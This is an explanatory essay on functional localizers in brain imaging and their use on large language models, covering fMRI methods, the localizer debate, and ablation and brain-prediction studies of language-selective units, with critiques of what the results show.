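# Functional localizers from brain imaging applied to language models, and what can be inferred from them

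## Functional localizers in brain imaging and the units of a language model

A functional localizer is a short brain-imaging experiment that finds a particular functional area in one person's brain. The person is scanned under two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading strings of invented words, and researchers mark the places that respond more strongly to the sentences. They then measure how those places respond in further experiments on the same person. Neuroscientists have used localizers since the 1990s to study vision, language and social reasoning. More recently, researchers have applied the procedure to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran it on 18 models in *The LLM Language Network*, and other groups have used the same approach to look for the parts of a model that matter for reasoning, social inference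 or safety. It is still unsettled how much anyone can conclude from such a search. The place to start is brain imaging, where researchers have argued about localizers for two decades.

### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, more oxygen-rich blood usually flows to it. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. The incoming oxygen-rich blood reduces this distortion and brightens the image. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* credits Ogawa and colleagues with first demonstrating the effect, in animal brain tissue in 1990. The response comes a few seconds after the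 neural activity, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*.

The image is made up of voxels, each covering a small block of tissue, typically about 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres in a language study. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives a density of about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, so a voxel full of cortex averages over more than a million neurons.

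The average is hard to interpret. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, reviews experiments that recorded from monkeys with electrodes and a scanner at the same time. The blood signal followed the input to an area and the processing inside it more closely than it followed the spikes the area sent out, and it sometimes stayed strong when spiking had stopped. A stronger signal may come from excitation, from excitation and inhibition rising together, or from a diffuse change in arousal or attention. Logothetis traces these limits to the wiring of the cortex, so better scanners are unlikely to remove them.

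A raw reading from one voxel is nearly useless because the brain is never idle. Someone reading a sentence is also looking at letters, staying awake and keeping still. Researchers therefore add a control condition that shares as much as possible with the target condition except the process of interest, and they study the difference between the two responses, called a contrast. This method assumes that a task can gain or lose one process without changing the others, and that assumption has its own problems.

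### Why researchers define areas by function

The usual contrast for language comes from *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010). Participants read sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S". Both involve letters and sounds, but only the sentences have word meanings to retrieve and combine. A stronger response to sentences might simply reflect attention, since sentences may be more interesting, so in a second experiment the researchers gave a small memory test after every item. Non-words are harder to remember, so any effect of effort should have favored the non-words, but the activations looked much the same as before. In a third experiment the researchers played the material aloud, and the areas again responded more strongly to sentences.

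Every participant showed activity in the left temporal and frontal lobes, though not in the same spots. The researchers aligned 25 brains to a standard template and counted how many people showed the effect at each voxel. The highest count was 18, in only two voxels. They also compared the fine pattern of response in one half of the scan with the pattern in the other half. The correlation averaged 0.52 within a person and 0.10 between different people, which suggests that a person's language areas are fairly stable but poorly predict where another person's are.

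This matters most where areas with different functions lie side by side. Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks link to speech, contains patches selective for language next to patches that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks. EvLab's *FAQ*, from the laboratory that Fedorenko leads, explains that averaging several brains together can make language and spatial working memory appear to share an area. When researchers instead use part of the data to pick each person's language-responsive voxels and the rest to measure them, those voxels show no response to spatial working memory.

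The 2010 procedure combines a rough map shared by everyone with voxels chosen for each individual. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues overlaid the 25 activation maps, and an algorithm divided the result into 180 parcels around its peaks. They kept the 16 parcels in which at least 20 people showed some activity. For each person, they then selected the voxels that responded within those parcels. They held out one run of every scan from this selection to check the chosen voxels, and later tested the regions on new participants and on speech. Thirteen regions passed, three of them with a borderline result on one test. The localizer's two conditions take 15 to 20 minutes of scanning.

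Later studies often select a fixed percentage of voxels instead of using a significance threshold. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, for example, uses the top 10% of voxels in each parcel, ranked by the *t* value of the contrast (the difference between the conditions divided by the uncertainty of that difference). This rule always selects some voxels, even if none in the parcel responds reliably to the contrast.

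### Three networks and the evidence from patients

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) summarize the findings of this work in *The language network as a natural kind*. In most people, the core language network consists of areas on the side of the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to written, spoken and signed language, during both understanding and production. Quite different contrasts also identify it, such as speech in one's own language against the same speech played backwards. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the non-linguistic tasks in their comparison, which include arithmetic and music.

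Two other networks are often active when people use language. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of mental effort, and its localizer contrasts hard problems with easy ones, such as remembering many positions on a grid versus remembering a few. The theory of mind network responds when people reason about what others think, and its localizer contrasts two kinds of short story. In a false-belief story, a woman leaves her keys on the table, her brother moves them while she is out, and the reader has to say where she will look. In a false-photograph story, somebody photographs the keys before the brother moves them, and the reader has to say where they are in the picture. Both stories require the reader to keep an outdated representation separate from the facts, but only the false-belief story requires reasoning about what someone thinks. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev report that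 neither network responds much to plain sentences. EvLab often runs all three localizers on the same person in one session.

None of this shows that a person needs a given area for any task. Evidence of that kind has mostly come from patients with brain damage. Damage to the language areas in adulthood, from a stroke for example, causes aphasia, a loss of the ability to understand or produce language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev write that when the damage stays mostly within those areas, patients lose language but can still do mathematics, reason in general and understand other people's mental states. Judging the meaning of pictures produces a moderate response in the language areas of healthy people, yet patients with severe aphasia do this task without impairment, so an area can respond reliably to a task without being necessary for it.

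The patient evidence has weaknesses. It is often unclear which areas a patient has lost, because lesions cross functional borders and hardly anyone has a localizer scan before a stroke. Patients with small lesions within the network tend to recover quickly, which Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev read as a sign of redundancy; a lasting deficit usually takes extensive damage. They also give little weight to patients who lose both language and reasoning, because the networks are neighbours and one stroke can easily damage both. That seems right as far as it goes, since these patients could have lost the two abilities for separate reasons, while a single patient who reasons well without language is enough to show that one can be lost without the other.

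Some neuroscientists dispute this account of the language network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention two criticisms. Murphy and Woolnough object that the case relies too heavily on selectivity in fMRI. Forkel and Hagoort doubt that command of linguistic form can be separated from the use of language to reason and get things done. The evidence from patients partly answers Murphy and Woolnough, since it is based on behaviour rather than blood flow. On the second criticism, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev themselves concede that "language" is a convenient shorthand for what the network does. The network does not, for instance, support connecting sentences into a story, which most people would count as part of language.

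### The 2006 dispute over localizers

In 2006, the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange that still contains most of the arguments about localizers. In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended localizers by comparing their use to finding the Gulf Stream. The place where the current leaves the American coast can shift a hundred kilometres north or south, so a ship looking for it measures water temperature instead of steering for a fixed longitude and latitude. They also argued that searching the whole brain involves tens of thousands of voxels and needs severe corrections against false positives, which many researchers skipped. Of 1,705 articles in one database that gave a *p* value for a brain location, 49% gave only uncorrected values. A localizer reduces the search to a handful of regions, and because those regions come from separate data, the noise that helped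 a voxel get selected cannot also inflate the result.

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006), in *A critique of functional localisers*, saw a localizer as a part separated from a larger factorial experiment, in which researchers combine every level of one factor with every level of another. Suppose a localizer finds an area that prefers faces to objects while people do a memory task, and the main experiment uses a different task. Nobody can say whether the preference for faces depends on the task, because the combinations needed to find out are missing. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, added that a researcher who looks at one region cannot know whether the rest of the brain responds in the same way, and that the average over a region is a fair summary only if its parts respond alike. They called the claim about statistical power "nonsense", since power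 depends on how much of the brain one searches, and a whole-brain analysis can restrict its search just as well.

Friston and Henson have the stronger argument about statistical power. Saxe and colleagues grant that regions chosen by anatomy bring the same statistical benefits; the main reason to choose by function is that anatomy often picks out the wrong place. Their answer to the concern about the rest of the brain was to run several localizers together and add a whole-brain analysis, which is sensible but implies that one localizer is not enough. Experiments can test whether each area's preference survives a change of task. The language network's preference for sentences seems to persist whether people read passively, memorise words or answer questions.

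Researchers still use regions defined by localizers, which Friston and Henson also predicted would disappear from the field. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* defines language and multiple demand areas separately in each person, and Van Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI*, adapted a language task into German for use before brain surgery.

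Defenders of functional localizers claimed less for a localized region than later users sometimes do. Saxe and colleagues held that a region's name "is a tool, not a conclusion", and gave an example of a localizer that works well but does not identify a unit of the mind. It reliably finds certain frontal and parietal regions, but these respond during such a wide range of tasks that the researchers who studied them argued against treating them as theoretical units.

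### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two main components. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It expands the token's list of numbers into a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. Attention and the MLP both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so each component receives the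 sum of the earlier components' outputs.

A unit here means one number in this internal state that a researcher can record and alter. Some studies use the residual stream after each layer (the block output), while others use MLP neurons or the output of attention. A finding about one kind of unit may not hold for another.

Researchers ablate a unit by disabling it while the model runs, either setting it to zero (zero ablation) or fixing it at its average over many texts (mean ablation). They then test what the model can no longer do. Hanna and colleagues point out that units are seldom at zero in normal use, so zeroing them may put the model into a state it never otherwise enters, and that unusual state may cause the damage.

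Even so, researchers can measure and manipulate a language model in ways a neuroscientist would envy. Hanna and colleagues list the methods available in humans as accidents of nature, such as strokes, and magnetic pulses through the skull, which are coarse. Optogenetics, the control of neurons with light, is much more precise but is available only in other animals. In a model, a researcher can record every unit's activity on any text with no lag or measurement noise. She can also disable a thousand units, restore them and disable a different thousand, knowing exactly which units she has disabled.

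One problem with applying localizers to language models is that a unit differs from both a voxel and a biological neuron. A voxel pools a huge number of adjacent cells, and neighbouring cortex often does related work, so it makes sense to smooth an activation map or draw a parcel around a peak. Units have no such neighbourhood, since shuffling the MLP neurons of a layer, together with their connections, would leave the model's text unchanged. A biological neuron is a cell with its own inputs and output, whereas a number in the residual stream is a sum to which every earlier component may have contributed. Later components read weighted mixtures of all these numbers, so nothing in the architecture ties a function to a single one.

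Matching across individuals also works differently in models. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues could lay one set of parcels over 25 brains because human brains share a rough anatomy. The five-hundredth unit in one model has no counterpart in a separately trained model, so function is about the only basis for comparison. A *t* value also means something different. In brain imaging, part of the variation behind it is noise from the scanner and the body, whereas in a model all of it comes from differences among the texts. A large *t* value in a model therefore means that a unit consistently separates these sentences from these non-words, even if the difference is tiny.

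## How a localizer is run on a language model, and the language-network result

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the sentence and non-word localizer on a language model and called the most selective units its language network. They then recorded those units' responses to new material, used them to predict brain recordings, and ablated the units. Much of the localizer's appeal is that finding the units requires no extra training or brain data.

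### From sentences to a ranked list of units

The material consists of 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all taken from the human experiments. One sentence is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one string begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs".

Matching the two conditions for length takes care because a model processes text as tokens. Common words are usually one token each, but an invented word such as "detlerence" splits into several, so 12 non-words make a much longer input than 12 words. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore cut every input off after 12 tokens. This keeps most of a sentence, but a string of non-words probably loses half its length or more, and its last remaining token may come from the middle of an invented word.

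For the language localizer, the researchers record the block output of every layer, but only at the last token of each text. Attention does not use later tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The recordings give 480 numbers for each unit, one per text.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, reuse the procedure to study grammar and describe a further step, which is to take the absolute value of each reading before comparing the conditions, so −3 counts the same as 3. A unit therefore "responds more strongly" to sentences if its values are further from zero in either direction. A unit with readings around 3 for every sentence and around −3 for every string of non-words would distinguish the two perfectly, but its contrast would be close to zero.

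The next step is to compute Welch's *t* for each unit:

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the unit's average magnitudes for sentences and for non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, both 240. The numerator is the contrast, and the denominator is its standard error, which estimates how much the contrast would vary if someone repeated the experiment with other sentences and non-words of the same kind. Welch's version of the test allows the two conditions to have different standard deviations.

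Suppose unit A averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions. The contrast is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240), or about 0.046, which gives a *t* of about 11. Unit B averages 40 for sentences and 36 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 8. Its contrast is 4, its standard error is about 0.73, and its *t* is about 5.5. Unit B's contrast is eight times that of unit A, but it ranks lower because its activations vary so much from one text to the next.

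The scale of a unit's activations does not affect its rank. Multiplying them all by 20 would leave the unit's *t* unchanged, because the contrast and the standard error would both grow 20-fold. With 240 texts per condition and equal standard deviations, *t* is about 11 times the difference between the condition means, measured in standard deviations. That difference is 1 for unit A and 0.5 for unit B.

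Finally, AlKhamissi and colleagues rank all of a model's units together by *t* and keep those with the highest positive values, usually the top 1%. A model with 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, has 131,072 units, so they keep about 1,310. Among the models they ablated, the top 1% ranges from 368 units in Gemma-2B to 2,048 in LLaMA-2-13B. Unit B would pass any ordinary test of significance, but whether it enters the language network depends on how many other units have a higher *t*. The brain-imaging method uses parcels to spread the selection over several regions, but this method has no equivalent, so one layer may supply hundreds of units and another none.

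The 131,072 units are not fully independent. In the residual stream, the 500th value after layer 10 is the 500th value after layer 9 plus layer 10's contribution. If an early layer writes a large value there, it may persist for many layers, and the localizer can select nearly the same signal several times.

A year earlier, the group had tried a slightly different version in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024). They recorded activity at four points inside each layer, including the outputs of attention and the MLP, and always kept 4,096 units. For LLaMA-2-7B that meant choosing from 524,288 candidates. In both versions, the main reason for using a localizer was to pick the units before comparing them with brain data, using separate material. Researchers who compared models with brains had usually picked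 whichever layer best predicted the brain data, so their choice depended on what they wanted to explain.

### Where the selected units lie

The 18 models come from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral, Falcon, Phi and Qwen families. None had more than about 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the researchers warn that larger models may be organised differently.

The selected units cluster in certain layers. Their distribution looks much the same before and after instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The clustering must therefore come from the base model's training on text prediction or from its architecture.

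Every model has a top 1% of units, so the researchers also computed a selectivity index that does not depend on a quota. For each layer, they took the units whose contrast was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, summed 1 minus each unit's *p* value, and divided by the number of units in the layer. Each significant unit has a *p* value below 0.05 and adds between 0.95 and 1 to the sum, so the index is close to the share of the layer's units that respond reliably differently to sentences and non-words. The index can be plotted against depth for models of different sizes.

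### What happened when the units were ablated

The ablation results for language come from ten of the 18 models. The same paper used the other eight in its tests of reasoning and social inference, where the results were mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026) mentions the 18 models and then the ablations, as if the ablation results covered all 18.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of language-selective units. For comparison they ablated equally many units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three different draws. They tested the models on three sets of English-language tasks:

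- SyntaxGym has 30 subtasks on syntax.
- BLiMP has 67 subtasks, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". The model passes if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would give 50%.
- GLUE has eight subtasks on broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The models saw two solved examples before each question.

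Averaged over the ten models, the scores came out as follows.

| Units ablated | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 56 | 73 |
| Random, 0.125% | 80 | 83 | 56 | 73 |
| Language-selective, 0.125% | 63 | 72 | 49 | 61 |
| Random, 1% | 78 | 81 | 54 | 71 |
| Language-selective, 1% | 34 | 59 | 41 | 45 |

At 0.125%, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a drop with a Cohen's *d* of 0.8 for language-selective units and 0.1 for random ones. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. At 1% the gap is much wider, and Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B score within two points of guessing on BLiMP.

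The drop in scores on GLUE looks smaller, but several models scored too low before ablation to fall much further. GPT2-Large scored 45 before any ablation and 40 after losing 1% of its units, on tasks that mostly offer two or three answers. Within GLUE, scores fell far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tasks about inference and pronouns. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those two tasks may rely on other units. Alternatively, the models may have done poorly on them even before ablation.

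The averages hide large differences between models, especially for the smallest ablation. Ablating only 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered its average score from 70 to 45. Ablating 163 units in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score only from 77 to 75, and GPT2-XL fell from 71 to 69. When the top 1% of units were ablated, every model lost at least 13 points, and LLaMA-2-13B lost 39. Ablating the top 1% therefore does far more damage than ablating a random 1% in all ten models, but ablating a few dozen units causes a large drop in only some of them.

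In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), a news item from the Swiss university where most of the team works, AlKhamissi puts the number of extremely relevant units at probably "less than 100 neurons or so – about 1% of units". These two figures don't match, because 1% is at least 368 units in every one of the ten models. The smallest ablation involved fewer than 100 units in three models, including GPT2-XL, whose performance barely dropped.

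The random ablations were harmless except in Gemma-2B, which lost nine points when a random 1% of its units were ablated. It must therefore have some units outside the selected set that matter a good deal. The random draws came from all units below the cut-off, so they could also include units with considerable language selectivity. That would tend to make the difference between ablating selected units and ablating random ones look smaller than it is.

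The damage shows in the text the models produce. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the intact models continue with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing the top 1% of language-selective units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "of An O of An O of". After a random ablation of the same size, four of the five models in this demonstration still completed the saying, and Gemma-2B wrote that the fox "jumped over the lazy lamb". The saying must have appeared thousands of times in every model's training data, so failure to complete it suggests very general damage.

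A narrower contrast leads to smaller losses in accuracy. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for each of BLiMP's 67 subtasks, in seven models, and again selected the top 1% of units. Zeroing those units lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from the same subtask by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. In Mistral-7B, which both groups tested, ablating the units for a particular point of grammar lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 13 points, while ablating those that distinguish sentences from non-words lowered it by about 22. The broader contrast seems to select units that do more than handle grammar.

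Researchers dispute how to interpret these results. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer partly selects outlier units, whose removal would severely impair a model on any task.

### Responses to new material

To check the selected units, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed four conditions from brain-imaging studies, with sentences and non-words that had played no part in the selection:

- ordinary sentences, which have both word meanings and syntax;
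- unconnected words, which are scrambled sentences and so have word meanings but no syntax;
- jabberwocky, in which invented words replace the content words but the syntax remains, as in "AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN";
- unconnected non-words, which have neither.

Human language areas respond most strongly to the sentences, less to the unconnected words and the jabberwocky, and least to the non-words. On average across ten models, the language-selective units showed a similar pattern, but randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences, although all the inputs had the same number of tokens.

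Unconnected words and jabberwocky fell between the extremes, although the selection did not force them to. This suggests that the selected units, taken together, are sensitive to both familiar words and syntax.

The qualification "taken together" matters because the published profile averages over hundreds of units per model and then over ten models. The same average could arise if some units responded only to familiar words and others only to syntax. According to Hanna and colleagues' summary of the evidence, word meaning and syntax do not engage separate regions of the human language network, so such a split would be a real difference between models and brains.

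A related model gives some support to the pattern. *TopoLM* (2024) arranged a language model's units on an artificial sheet and trained the model so that neighbouring units would respond alike. Several separate clusters of language-selective units emerged. Most had consistent profiles, which mostly matched the ordering found in the brain.

A more serious problem is that the same group had found a brain-like profile in an untrained network a year earlier. In the 2024 study, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the localizer on a small network that consisted of little more than attention and had random weights. The selected units had response profiles similar to those of human language areas, including a greater sensitivity to differences in words than to differences in syntax. Since the network had not learned what any word means, it was presumably responding to regularities in the tokens, which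 differ between real and invented words. If so, a brain-like profile is weak evidence that a model has developed a specialised language network through training.

### Predicting brain recordings

For the other, quantitative comparison with the brain, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave a model the sentences that people had read in a scanner. They fitted a regression on part of the data to predict the people's brain activity from the activity of a chosen set of units, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the rest. If language-selective units resemble the human language network, they should predict its activity better than random units do.

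AlKhamissi and colleagues used two collections of recordings. For the first, Tuckute and colleagues had scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences and averaged the language network's response to each one. For the second, Pereira and colleagues had scanned 15 people reading short passages on many topics, one sentence at a time. AlKhamissi and colleagues never put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting and the testing data. Otherwise the regression could have scored well from the topic alone.

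Language-selective units predicted better than random units only in small sets, among sets ranging from 0.03125% to 1% of a model's units. For the passages, the advantage was statistically significant only up to 0.0625%, which is 81 units in a model like LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the separate sentences, it was significant up to 0.25%, or 327 units. At 1%, the set size that produced the largest ablation effects, the difference was not significant for either collection.

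Much of what a model represents about a sentence is probably spread over a great many units, so a thousand random units contain about as much of it as a thousand selected ones. The localizer finds units that are individually more informative. This result is more modest than the claim in the paper's abstract. There, AlKhamissi and colleagues state that language-selective units align better with brain recordings, without mentioning the size of the set. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* repeats the claim, also without the set size.

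Untrained networks cause difficulties here too. In the 2024 study, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 4,096 units from trained and untrained versions of six models and measured how well those units predicted five sets of brain recordings. Units from the trained GPT2-XL averaged a correlation of 0.21, and those from the untrained version 0.15. In LLaMA-2-7B, the untrained version did better, at 0.24 compared with 0.18 for the trained version. The highest correlation, 0.32, came from the small attention network with random weights.

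The researchers checked for trivial explanations. Shuffling the words of a sentence lowered the correlations on some of the recordings, and sentence length and position accounted for only a small part of the correlations. They concluded that the correlations arose mainly because attention mixes information from many tokens, which it does even with random weights. They also drew the bold conclusion that the human language system may itself work like a generic, untrained encoder that passes its output to a trained decoder. For localizers, the result implies that units can predict activity in the language network quite well even in a model that hasn't learned language.

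### The conclusion and the comparison with aphasia

AlKhamissi and colleagues call their findings "compelling evidence that specialized language units emerge within LLMs". Their strongest claim is that every model they examined contains a small set of units analogous to the human language network. These units respond more strongly to language than to other input, and the model cannot process language properly without them. Because the units the model needs for language also respond like the brain's language areas, the researchers suggest that models and brains may share computations as well as representations. They also ask whether learning to predict the next word always produces a language network, and whether the same simple objective could explain why the brain has one.

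The ablations are the best support for this. Their effect is large and appears in all ten models at 1%, and a control rules out the number of lost units as the explanation. The response profiles and brain predictions add less support than they first seem to, because networks with random weights also do well on both.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison with the brain. Neuroscientists can test which abilities people with aphasia retain by presenting tasks without sentences, for example as pictures or sums. The models in this study take only text as input. The researchers write that a model without its language-selective units cannot understand its input, so it fails every task posed in words. The separation between language and other abilities, which did most to persuade neuroscientists that the human network is specialised for language, is "not evident" in these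 models.

Martin Schrimpf, one of the senior researchers, was more optimistic when he spoke to EPFL. He compared the ablated models to stroke patients who have severe language problems "while everything else is intact", and guessed that a model's other abilities would probably survive too, though he added that the team had not tested this. His guess is hard to reconcile with the caveat in the paper. A model that answers "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" may still have working machinery for arithmetic, or it may be broken throughout, and the three benchmarks can't show which because they all consist of English text. Equations and code would have been an obvious first test, since the researchers had already used both as examples of non-linguistic input, but they used them only to measure how strongly the units respond.

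AlKhamissi has proposed a better test: ablate the language-selective units of a model that also accepts images, then ask it to identify objects or do mathematics from pictures. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes one suitable model, which processes images, sound and text. A contrast picked out 622 units in this model with a clear preference for meaningful sentences.

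## Selectivity and what a contrast between two conditions isolates

AlKhamissi and colleagues call a unit language-selective if it ranks in the top 1% on a single comparison between sentences and non-words. Neuroscientists often mean more than this when they call a brain area selective. The word has at least three meanings, and evidence of selectivity in one sense may be only weak evidence of selectivity in the others.

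### Three meanings of selectivity

In its weakest sense, selectivity is a difference in response between two conditions. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) defines a voxel's language selectivity in this sense, as its response to sentences minus its response to non-words. A large difference does not show how the voxel responds to music, arithmetic or faces.

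Selectivity can also mean a preference that holds over many conditions. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev report selectivity in this stronger sense in the brain's language network, where the preference for language is at least twofold. The strongest meaning is exclusivity, where a unit responds to only one kind of input. The language network is not exclusive, since it responds moderately when people judge the meaning of pictures. Nobody could fully establish exclusivity, because there is always another input to try.

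Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured preferences over many conditions with an index adapted from neuroscience. They studied networks that sort images into classes, and computed each unit's average activity for every class:

selectivity = (M_max − M_rest) / (M_max + M_rest)

The selectivity index is (M_max − M_rest)/(M_max + M_rest), where M_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and M_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. An index of 0 means the two averages are equal, and an index of 1 means only one class activates the unit. A unit that responds twice as strongly to one class as to the rest has an index of only one third.

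Morcos and colleagues point out that the index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated their analyses with a measure of how much information a unit's activity carries about the class. The formula also assumes that activity is never negative. This held for their networks, which replaced negative values with zero, but the residual stream of a language model contains both positive and negative values. Averages of 3 and −1 would give an index of 2, and averages of 1 and −1 would mean dividing by zero.

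The *t* value in a localizer measures the difference between conditions relative to its standard error, so it can be high when the index is low. Suppose a unit averages 10.0 for sentences and 9.9 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 240 texts per condition. Its *t* is about 11, high enough that it might be selected for the language network, but its index is 0.005. Another unit has a value of 1 for five of the 240 sentences and 0 for every other text. Its index is 1, the maximum, but its *t* is only about 2.3. A localizer would therefore rank the first unit higher, despite its much lower index.

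A unit that a narrow contrast picks out may also respond to many other things. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a separate localizer for each of 67 points of English grammar, and one unit in Gemma ranked in the top 1% for 52 of them. A researcher who had run only one of those contrasts might have described it as a unit for, say, subject-verb agreement.

### The subtraction assumption

Even a large, reliable difference between conditions needs interpreting, and the reasoning used to interpret it goes back to Franciscus Donders, a nineteenth-century physiologist. According to *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015), he was the first to apply subtraction to cognition. He compared how long people took to make a simple response with how long they took when they also had to choose between responses, and attributed the extra time to the choice. Brain imaging applies the same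 reasoning to brain activity instead of reaction times.

Attributing the difference between two conditions to one mental process depends on an assumption called pure insertion, which is that the target condition adds that process to the control condition and leaves all the others unchanged. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes the assumption as two claims, that separable processes exist and that they hardly influence one another.

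Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, argued that brains do not work this way. They used a factorial design to study how people recognise and name objects. Some invented numbers for one brain region show what such a design can reveal:

| | Coloured shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | 10 | 12 |
| Naming | 10 | 16 |

Retrieving a name has no effect when people look at shapes (10 in both rows). Seeing an object instead of a shape adds 2 during viewing but 6 during naming. The difference between these effects, 4, is the interaction. A researcher with only the objects column would subtract 12 from 16 and conclude that the region retrieves names, although name retrieval alone does not activate it.

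Friston and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where the response to objects depended heavily on whether people were retrieving the objects' names. They concluded that the region takes part in retrieving names, but only when there is an object to name. A single subtraction cannot distinguish this from a role in name retrieval that doesn't depend on an object being present.

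How badly the assumption fails depends on the task. *Mind the gap*, a review of research on creativity, describes it as workable for perception and other well-controlled tasks but hard to satisfy for complex ones. For example, solving a problem by sudden insight differs from solving it analytically in several ways, including getting stuck and then seeing the problem afresh. Reasoning about beliefs is probably closer to this case than to perception.

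There is no obvious way to avoid interactions in language models. Within each attention head, the weights on a token's context sum to one, so more weight on one word means less on others. The MLP is also not additive, so two inputs together can have an effect that neither has alone. An ordinary transformer also runs every layer on every token, whatever the text contains, so there is no pause between processes to use as a baseline.

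### What else differs between the conditions

Sentences and non-words differ in tokenization as well as in grammar and meaning. The tokenizer splits non-words into fragments, so a unit could have a high *t* value because it responds to common tokens or to the end of a complete word.

The two conditions also differ in predictability. A model trained to predict text can predict much of a sentence but little of a string such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Recording at the last token, as the localizer does, adds to this difference because late layers prepare the prediction of the next token. The model may predict a new word after a sentence fragment, and the rest of the word after half an invented one. A unit in a late layer could respond to that difference without doing anything one would call language processing.

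*An information theory account of cognitive control* raises a similar worry about brain imaging. Researchers almost never measure how much information the two conditions contain, so a difference in activation might reflect information load or the probability of events.

The tests on new material help with some of these problems. Scrambled sentences keep the familiar words, but the language-selective units responded to them less than to intact sentences, so word frequency cannot fully explain the responses. Predictability is harder to rule out, because it could plausibly produce the same ordering of the four conditions in those tests. The weaker response to C++ code is better evidence against that explanation, since code is usually at least as easy for language models to predict as prose.

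The reasoning contrast has more serious problems. In the scanner, hard additions, such as 18 + 5, have results above 20, and easy ones have results below 10. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the problems somewhat harder for models. Their 100 hard questions use numbers between 100 and 200, and their 100 easy ones use numbers between 1 and 20. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers, or to longer strings of digits in models that split numbers up, would therefore appear to respond to difficulty.

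The "easy" and "hard" labels also do not always fit the questions. One of the easy questions is 7 + 15, which would count as hard in the brain imaging experiment because the result is 22. Hard questions can be subtractions, so 151 − 150 would count as hard. The prompts also include the answer, as in "Solve 151 + 192?" followed by 343, so the model never has to produce the answer itself. In people, the contrast works because larger sums take more effort. A model performs the same number of operations per token in both conditions, and it is not clear what would correspond to effort.

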